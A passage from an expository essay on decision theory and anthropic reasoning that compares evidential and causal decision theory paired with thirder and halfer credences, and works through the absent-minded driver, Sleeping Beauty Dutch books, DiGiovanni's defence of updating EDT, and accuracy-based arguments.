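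In 2026 Tewolde and colleagues tested such searches on 61 problems. In some, an AI agent cannot tell a test from deployment. Others resemble Battleship, except that the player forgets her misses, as a system might have to forget the private data of unsuitable candidates. The rest are random. They compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees a global optimum if it finishes, with versions of gradient descent and of *regret matching*. Regret matching keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current policy, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals.

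Gurobi finished on only 28% of the problems. Plain gradient descent reached a KKT point, to within a small tolerance, on 72%, and a variant of regret matching called RM+ did so on 90%. On a simulation problem with about four million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45, and both reached the same payoff. AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent, converged on 98% of problems, but only after the researchers picked the best of 27 settings. It matched the best payoff found by any method on 61% of problems, compared with 70% for RM+.

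In the paper's main results, wherever Gurobi finished, the faster methods also found an optimal policy. This is encouraging for CDT with GT, but most of those games were small. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a policy worth 0.69 when its time ran out, while RM+ had settled on one worth 0.65. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a game in which both gradient descent and regret matching end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff.

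### Different information, same choice

The proof for EDT with GDH holds the rest of the policy fixed while the player varies her choice at one information set. For an evidential reasoner, this means assuming that she learns from her choice what she does whenever she has exactly this information, and nothing about what she does otherwise. But if the red and blue rooms differ only in colour, choosing A in one is surely evidence that she chooses A in the other.

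That would help her in the coordination game, where she could reason her way to B, but it hurts her in other games. Conitzer describes a three-sided coin that lands heads, tails or on its edge with equal probability. Beauty wakes once in one room after heads, once in another after tails, and once in each after an edge. Each press of Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and each press of Right pays 2 after an edge. Ex ante, always pressing Left is best, with an expected payoff of 2 against 4/3 for always pressing Right. But when she wakes in the first room, she assigns probability 1/2 each to heads and edge. If she thinks she will act the same way in both rooms, Left seems worth 1/2 × 3 = 3/2 and Right 1/2 × 4 = 2, so she presses Right.

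In Conitzer's Dutch book, the same reasoning leads to a guaranteed loss. Beauty wakes on Monday in a white or a black room, depending on a fair coin. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's. On Sunday a bookie offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Each time she wakes in a white or a black room, he offers another that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite colour to Monday's.

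| | "Grey" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +22 | −20 |
| Bets on waking | −24 | +9 and +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Sunday's bet has an expected gain of 1, so it is attractive on any view. In a white room, Beauty's credence in "opposite" should be 2/3, and thirders and halfers should agree on this because no play visits the white room twice. A causal reasoner values the waking bet at 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2 and declines. An evidential reasoner who expects to make the same choice in the black room counts two bets after "opposite", so she values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4 and accepts. By symmetry she also accepts in the black room, and the Sunday and waking bets together lose her 2 whatever happens.

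She goes wrong by excluding some plays. Accepting in the black room costs her 24 if black is followed by grey, but in the white room she knows that this play has not happened, so she counts her black-room bets only where they win. From Sunday's perspective, which includes every play, always taking the waking bet loses 3 on average.

This does not refute the theorem. If Beauty holds her black-room choice fixed, as the definition of the pairing requires, she values the bet at −2 and declines. Conitzer finds that response "highly unappealing". He imagines that a neurological examination has shown her that room colour does not influence how she decides, which would make it unreasonable to treat the two choices as unrelated. An imperfect connection can also lead her to accept. If accepting in one room raises the probability that she accepts in the other by d, she values the bet at −2 + 6d, so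 she accepts when d is above one third.

The bookie has no unfair advantage here. He needs to know only the colour of the room, so he could undergo the same memory loss as Beauty and still win. Forgetting is not essential either, since Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who think alike, wake in separate rooms and share a bank account. He is more cautious about calling a pair irrational than about calling a single person irrational, but he concludes that EDT is at fault, because the credences are not in dispute. In his view, EDT counts an act once for every similar situation, while halfing fails to give extra weight to plays with several indistinguishable wakings. He regards both as mistakes, which cancel only if the similar situations are also the ones the agent cannot tell apart.

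### Same information, different choices

The match can also fail in the other direction. Anthony DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that people in the same epistemic situation might still choose differently. In his example, adapted from one by Joe Carlsmith, you are one of ten people in a room with their eyes closed. God picks one person at random and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, only that person gets a red jacket, and if it lands tails, everyone does. God offers each person in a red jacket a deal that pays 1 + C if the coin landed heads and costs 1 if it landed tails. You find yourself wearing a red jacket, and you know that anyone else wearing one reasons just as you do.

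Before the toss, the deal is worth 1/2 × 1/10 × (1 + C) − 1/2 to each person, so taking it is a good policy only if C is above 9. DiGiovanni's evidential reasoner follows a rule that, like GDH, excludes only the possibilities in which nobody has her evidence. Someone would wear a red jacket however the coin landed, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If she cares equally about everyone's money and is certain that they all choose alike, she compares a gain of 1 + C with a loss of 10, so she also takes the deal only if C is above 9.

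Now suppose that unconscious differences can lead the others to a different decision, so that her accepting raises the probability of each of them accepting by only k. She then values the deal at

1/2 × (1 + C) − 1/2 × (1 + 9k),

which is positive whenever C is above 9k. If k is 1/2 and C is 6, she accepts. If all ten reason this way and do accept, they lose 1.5 between them on average. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts for any positive C. A causal reasoner with GT, by contrast, gives heads a credence of 1/11 and finds the threshold at 9 however closely the others' choices follow hers.

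DiGiovanni presents such cases as plausible rather than established, and much depends on how people who deliberate in the same way could decide differently. Randomizing is not enough, because a driver who continues at one exit and leaves at the other may still have used the same probability at both, which is all the proof requires. The red-jacket case requires the policies themselves to differ, as they might if the driver were more tired by the second exit. The weaker the connection between the decisions, the closer evidential reasoning comes to causal reasoning with a halfer's credence.

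## Mismatched pairings, sure losses and what they show about belief

Causal reasoning with a halfer's credence goes wrong even in the driver's problem. Suppose that he follows CDT but takes his credences from GDH, which gives 1 − p/2 to the first exit and p/2 to the second. Continuing is then worth (1 − p/2)(4 − 3p) + p/2, and exiting is worth 2p. These are equal when

3p² − 13p + 8 = 0,

which gives p ≈ 0.74. For smaller p continuing looks better, and for larger p exiting does, so he settles there. Judged from the bar, the trip is worth about 1.32 instead of 4/3. He gives too little credence to the second exit, which is where he ought to leave, and so he drives on too often.

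Combining EDT with GT leads to the opposite mistake. When this driver considers continuing with probability q, he takes q to describe both exits, and his credences become 1/(1 + q) and q/(1 + q). He therefore maximizes

[(4q − 3q²) + q(4 − 3q)]/(1 + q) = (8q − 6q²)/(1 + q),

and the maximum is at q = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The ex ante value there is only about 1.28. GT raises his credence that he gets past the first exit on this trip from q to 2q/(1 + q). Since leaving too early seems less of a danger than it is, he leaves too often.

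The losses are small here, but two examples from Conitzer show larger ones. Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and each time she presses Left or Right. Left pays 3 after heads, and each press of Right pays 2 after tails. Always pressing Right is worth 2 ex ante and always pressing Left is worth 3/2, yet a causal halfer compares 1/2 × 3 with 1/2 × 2 and presses Left. If Left pays 5 instead, always pressing Left is the better plan, by 5/2 to 2, but an evidential thirder compares 1/3 × 5 with 2/3 × 4 and presses Right.

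If Beauty wakes n times and gains the same amount each time, her total is n times that gain. Under GT, the factor of n enters through her credence. Under EDT, it enters through the number of acts she takes herself to be choosing. An agent who uses both therefore counts the gain n² times, and one who uses neither counts it once.

| Pairing | Weight on a gain repeated n times | Driver's probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
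|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with GT | n | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with GDH | n | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with GT | n² | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| CDT with GDH | 1 | 0.74 | 1.32 |

### Sure losses

A bookie can turn either miscount into a guaranteed loss. In *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) constructs a Dutch book against evidential thirders and analyses Christopher Hitchcock's earlier one against causal halfers. In both, the bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes. Each bet includes a small incentive, set here at $1.

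| | EDT with thirding: heads | EDT with thirding: tails | CDT with halfing: heads | CDT with halfing: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +17 | −14 | −13 | +16 |
| Bets on waking | −19 | +6 and +6 | +11 | −9 and −9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Each Sunday bet has an expected gain of $1.50, so Beauty accepts it whatever her views. The evidential thirder expects to accept her waking bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at 1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 12 = 5/3 and accepts. The causal halfer is offered a different waking bet. She considers only the present bet, values it at 1/2 × 11 − 1/2 × 9 = 1, and also accepts. Each loses $2 in total however the coin lands. An evidential halfer or a causal thirder would refuse both waking bets.

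A fair Dutch book requires that Beauty know what the bookie will offer and when. Briggs faults Joseph Halpern's attempted Dutch book against thirders on this ground. If the bookie makes his second offer only on Monday, and Beauty knows this, she can infer the day from the offer, so her credence in heads becomes 1/2 and she refuses the bet. If he repeats the offer on Tuesday, she makes a profit when the coin lands tails. Hitchcock's bookie avoids this problem by sleeping and waking on Beauty's schedule.

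Briggs also proves that causal thirders and evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books of this kind. The proof assumes that Beauty is certain to bet the same way whenever she has the same information, that her betting gives no evidence about the coin, and that the bets have no side effects. Under these conditions, both kinds of agent accept a bet only if it raises their expected total as judged on Sunday, and bets that each raise the expected total cannot together lose money in every case. The proof does not cover matching choices made on different information, which Conitzer's Dutch book against evidential halfers relies on.

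DiGiovanni cites the 2024 version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's working paper, alongside Briggs, for the objection that evidential thirders accept sure losses. He adds that Section 5.5 of the working paper gives a similar Dutch book, with a different set-up, against EDT paired with a version of halfing. This version treats one's present waking as a random draw, so it weights each possible world by the share of its observations that match one's own. It gives heads 1/2 in the original Sleeping Beauty problem, so Briggs's bets do not lead an agent who uses it to a sure loss.

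A different set-up can produce a sure loss, as in the earlier example where Beauty sees one of two fair coins each day. On Sunday, the bookie offers a bet that pays her 11 if the coins differ, but costs her 17 if both land heads and 1 if both land tails. Its expected gain is 1. Whenever she sees heads, he offers a ticket that gains her 8 if the coins match and loses her 12 if they differ. Under the rule, her credence in a match is then 1/2. As an evidential reasoner, she expects to buy two tickets if the coins match, so she values buying at 1/2 × 16 − 1/2 × 12 = 2. Her total is −17 + 16 after two heads, 11 − 12 if the coins differ, and −1 after two tails, so she loses 1 every time. With GDH's credence of 1/3, she would have refused the ticket.

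### A defence of 0.53

Some defend the driver's figure of 0.53 without starting from EDT. They argue that he learns something when he comes to an exit. They divide the journey into two periods, so each of the three possible trips contains two moments at which he might find himself. At one of these six moments, he has already left at the first exit and is in the disastrous area. Seeing an exit rules that moment out, and ordinary conditionalization then gives the same credences as GT. He then chooses a single probability of continuing for the whole trip, which comes to √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. On this view there is no paradox, because the driver at an exit has information that he lacked in the bar, where 2/3 was the right answer.

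The same defenders argue that only these credences protect him from a Dutch book. Let s be his probability, in the bar, of getting past the first exit, and let t be his credence at an exit that this is such a trip. A bookie offers one bet on the matter in the bar and another at every exit, so the driver makes the roadside bet twice if he gets past. If he values a roadside bet by what it pays at the present exit alone, he is safe only if

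t/(1 − t) = 2s/(1 − s).

The result is correct, but it does not favour 0.53. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 and uses GT also satisfies the condition, with s = 2/3 and t = 4/5. Moreover, valuing only the present bet is causal reasoning, whereas 0.53 comes from treating a single choice as settling both exits. If the driver valued his bets that way, he would count the roadside bet twice on trips that get past the first exit, and he would avoid a sure loss only if t = s, as GDH requires. A driver who treats his bets and his driving alike, and adopts the credences that protect him from a sure loss, continues with probability 2/3 on either theory.

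The standard for judging ways of choosing remains in dispute. Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which ones fit the best advance plan, and the defenders of 0.53 deny that a driver's choice on the road has to fit that plan. They accept that on the road he would regret having bound himself to 2/3, although in the bar he would have paid up to about 0.06 for a device that bound him to it.

### From good results to correct beliefs

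Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers. To get from there to a verdict on what Beauty should believe, one needs four premises:

1. Choices made during the game should agree with the best advance plan, or at least should not add up to a sure loss.
2. One particular decision theory, such as EDT, is correct.
3. Given that theory, only one rule for self-locating belief leads to such choices.
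4. Beliefs that lead to good choices are for that reason correct.

The claim that only one rule succeeds is too strong. An evidential halfer's bets depend on her credence in heads, but not on how she divides the rest of her credence between Monday and Tuesday. A Beauty who gave heads 1/2 and was certain at every waking that it was Monday would refuse the same Dutch books, even though she would be wrong every Tuesday she woke after tails. So success at betting supports at most part of a belief rule.

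Conitzer gives a reason to doubt that good choices are evidence of correct beliefs. He adds a biased coin to Three Awakenings. With probability 99% it lands heads and the original payouts apply, and with probability 1% it lands tails and every press of Left pays $100. Beauty wakes three times either way, so her credence in heads should be 99%. If she reasons causally and assumes that she presses the same button on the other two days, she presses Right, and her expected payout is $99. If she mistakenly had a credence of 1% in heads, she would press Left, and her expected payout would be $201.

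Conitzer directs this warning at James Shaw, who designed a game to show that thirders choose badly. In Shaw's game Beauty wakes once after heads and four times after tails. After heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After tails, she receives $200 if she presses Right every day, or if she presses Left on Monday and Right at least once later. Otherwise she receives $100. Always pressing Left has an expected payoff of $250, and always pressing Right has one of $200. Yet a causal thirder who assumes that she presses the same button on all other days finds Right better by $20, whichever button that is. Conitzer blames her failure to coordinate with herself on other days, not her credence. The slope argument for CDT with GT supports his diagnosis. Shaw forbids randomizing, but if Beauty could press Right with a probability of about 0.09, she would expect about $252, so the thirder is right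 that Beauty can improve on always pressing Left.

Conitzer's theorem is meant to remove this source of error by covering additive games, in which the separate choices need no coordination. He thinks the causal thirder's success in these games shows "some merit" in thirding but does not settle the matter. A cleaner test would use a Beauty who cares only about the present moment and receives chocolate as soon as she acts, so that her choices would reveal her beliefs without interference from other days. But Conitzer suspects that we would learn little more from such a restricted case than from asking about her beliefs directly.

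### Double counting and its defenders

Paul Christiano argues against combining EDT with updating, using an example that does not need a bookie and that DiGiovanni quotes. You give a mathematical statement a probability of 1/2, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Christiano thinks you should clearly bet as if the probability were 99%. But suppose that many copies of you each consult a calculator, with independent errors, and that you care about all their winnings. Updating on the report favours truth by 99 to 1. In addition, 99 times as many copies see this report if the statement is true than if it is false, and your choice is correlated with theirs. An evidential reasoner who multiplies these two factors will risk 9,801 units to win one.

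A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay compares this to making purple paint from two recipes. One adds red before blue and the other adds it after, so anyone who follows both adds too much red. DiGiovanni replies that the comparison fails because an updating rule concerns what is the case, while EDT concerns what to do, so they are not recipes for the same thing. Their purposes do differ, but that doesn't change the arithmetic. If betting at 9,801 to 1 is a mistake, some part of the combination must change, so DiGiovanni's case depends on denying that it is a mistake.

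He does so by asking which options the agent has. If Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she sees that Briggs's bets together lose money and commits to taking only the Sunday bet. If she makes no commitment, she has already taken the Sunday bet when she wakes. She then believes that tails is more likely and expects to gain from the bet she is offered. Under EDT, she should choose the best available act, and a policy she never adopted gives her no reason to refuse.

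One reply appeals to dynamic consistency. Judged from Sunday, the waking bet loses $3.50 on average, so Beauty would pay up to that much to stop herself from accepting it. It seems odd to endorse a way of forming beliefs while paying to avoid acting on it. DiGiovanni answers that Beauty does act on her beliefs whenever she has a decision to make, and that a commitment removes the decision. This is consistent, but it concedes that her choices at the time match the best plan only if something else holds her to it, which is the issue Oesterheld and Conitzer's question raises.

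A more radical reply is that an agent should always make the best choice according to a prior, whatever she has since learned. DiGiovanni calls this normative updatelessness. He doesn't claim to refute it, but he sees no reason to give weight, once awake, to a world where the coin landed the other way, since that world doesn't exist. Appealing to updateless choice also doesn't help halfers defend their view. An agent who picks the best policy by her prior will do well whatever she believes on waking, so her success is no evidence for any rule of self-locating belief.

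Another commenter points out that agents who foresee such conflicts would do well to make themselves updateless, and that hardly anyone would then still update in DiGiovanni's way. DiGiovanni replies that these agents should freeze the beliefs they have when they do so, including any earlier updates. When the commenter asks why one shouldn't go back to the beliefs one had at fifteen, DiGiovanni answers that his younger self never bound him to anything.

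DiGiovanni's other main objection is to letting a decision theory determine beliefs. Suppose Beauty is unsure whether CDT or EDT is correct. If her credence must suit her decision theory, a good argument about Newcomb's problem should move her credence in heads between 1/3 and 1/2, although the argument has nothing to do with the coin. Her credence would also depend on how generous she is. In a version with two people instead of two wakings, an evidential reasoner who cares only about her own money counts a bet after tails once, so she needs a thirder's credence to bet as the pair would have wanted. If she cares about both people equally, she needs a halfer's credence to do so.

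This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a credence in heads to be an estimate of how the coin landed. It is less serious if self-locating credences are partly tools for choosing well. Cooper and colleagues come close to this view, though they also want the beliefs to be reasonable.

DiGiovanni prefers to settle the question on epistemic grounds. He asks how likely he was to exist in a given world and, if he did, how likely he was to be any particular observer there. Assuming he was equally likely to be each observer, thirding follows if worlds with more observers were more likely to contain him, and the rule based on shares of observations follows if they were not. A commenter objects that he gives no argument for this assumption. DiGiovanni calls it plausible but has some sympathy for the alternative, on which he could only ever have been the person he is.

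The exchange continued into 2026, when a January comment on Christiano's post and a March essay, *How to not do decision theory backwards*, both linked to DiGiovanni's defence.

### Accuracy instead of payoffs

One can also judge beliefs by how close they come to the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 or 0. If Beauty's credence in heads is x, her score is (1 − x)² after heads and x² at each waking after tails, and lower is better. Whether thirding or halfing does better depends on how one combines the two tails wakings:

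expected total: 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × 2x², lowest at x = 1/3

expected average: 1/2 × (1 − x)² + 1/2 × x², lowest at x = 1/2.

Briggs uses decision theory to choose between total and average inaccuracy. An inaccurate belief on Monday does not cause another on Tuesday, so a causal reasoner should count each waking separately and minimize the total. But the Monday belief is conclusive evidence of the Tuesday one, so an evidential reasoner who added up their inaccuracies would give too much weight to worlds with two wakings, and should use the average. Accuracy therefore leads to the same two pairings as betting and provides no independent way to decide between them.

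Accuracy can support a particular credence if there are other reasons to prefer the average measure to the total. In *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, Schwarz (2025) considers Fred, whom a machine will scan and destroy overnight, then rebuild on one moon if a coin lands heads or on each of two moons if it lands tails. Under the total measure, Fred should wake up with a credence of 2/3 in tails. By the same reasoning, anyone undecided about a physical theory on which people constantly split in two should grow ever more confident in it without any relevant evidence. If accuracy scores are positive, the total measure also favours splitting into many people with terrible beliefs over remaining one person with excellent ones. Schwarz therefore uses the average, which gives Beauty a credence of 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in each tails waking.

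GDH gives the same numbers, but the two views differ once Beauty learns that it is Monday. On Schwarz's account, her credence in heads should then rise to 2/3, as Lewis held, which exposes her to Draper and Pust's Dutch book. The most accurate way of updating, by this measure, therefore leaves her open to a sure loss.

Schwarz also agrees with thirders about the evidence. What Beauty knows about the experiment supports the four combinations of coin and day equally, and being awake rules out heads on Tuesday, so the probability of heads is 1/3. In his view, halfers answer a different question about how her beliefs should change from Sunday onwards when she may be about to lose information. If he is right, she can rationally hold a credence of 1/2 while her present evidence supports 1/3, and some of the dispute between halfers and thirders comes from confusing the two questions.

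Decision theory may still bear on what Beauty should believe at the end of the experiment. In *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, Schwarz discusses Kenny Easwaran's question of how confident Beauty should be in heads on Wednesday. The comparison with Fred suggests 2/3, because after tails the Monday Beauty has no effect on Wednesday's beliefs. Schwarz doubts that the comparison extends this far, and asks instead what credence Beauty should plan to wake up with when she goes to sleep. An evidential Beauty can reason that whatever she plans will be her credence on Wednesday, so she should plan on 1/2. The question is harder for a causal Beauty, because her plan has no effect if it is Monday and the coin landed tails. An analogous bet against a perfect twin has its only equilibrium at 1/2, but Schwarz does not know how to derive the answer directly.
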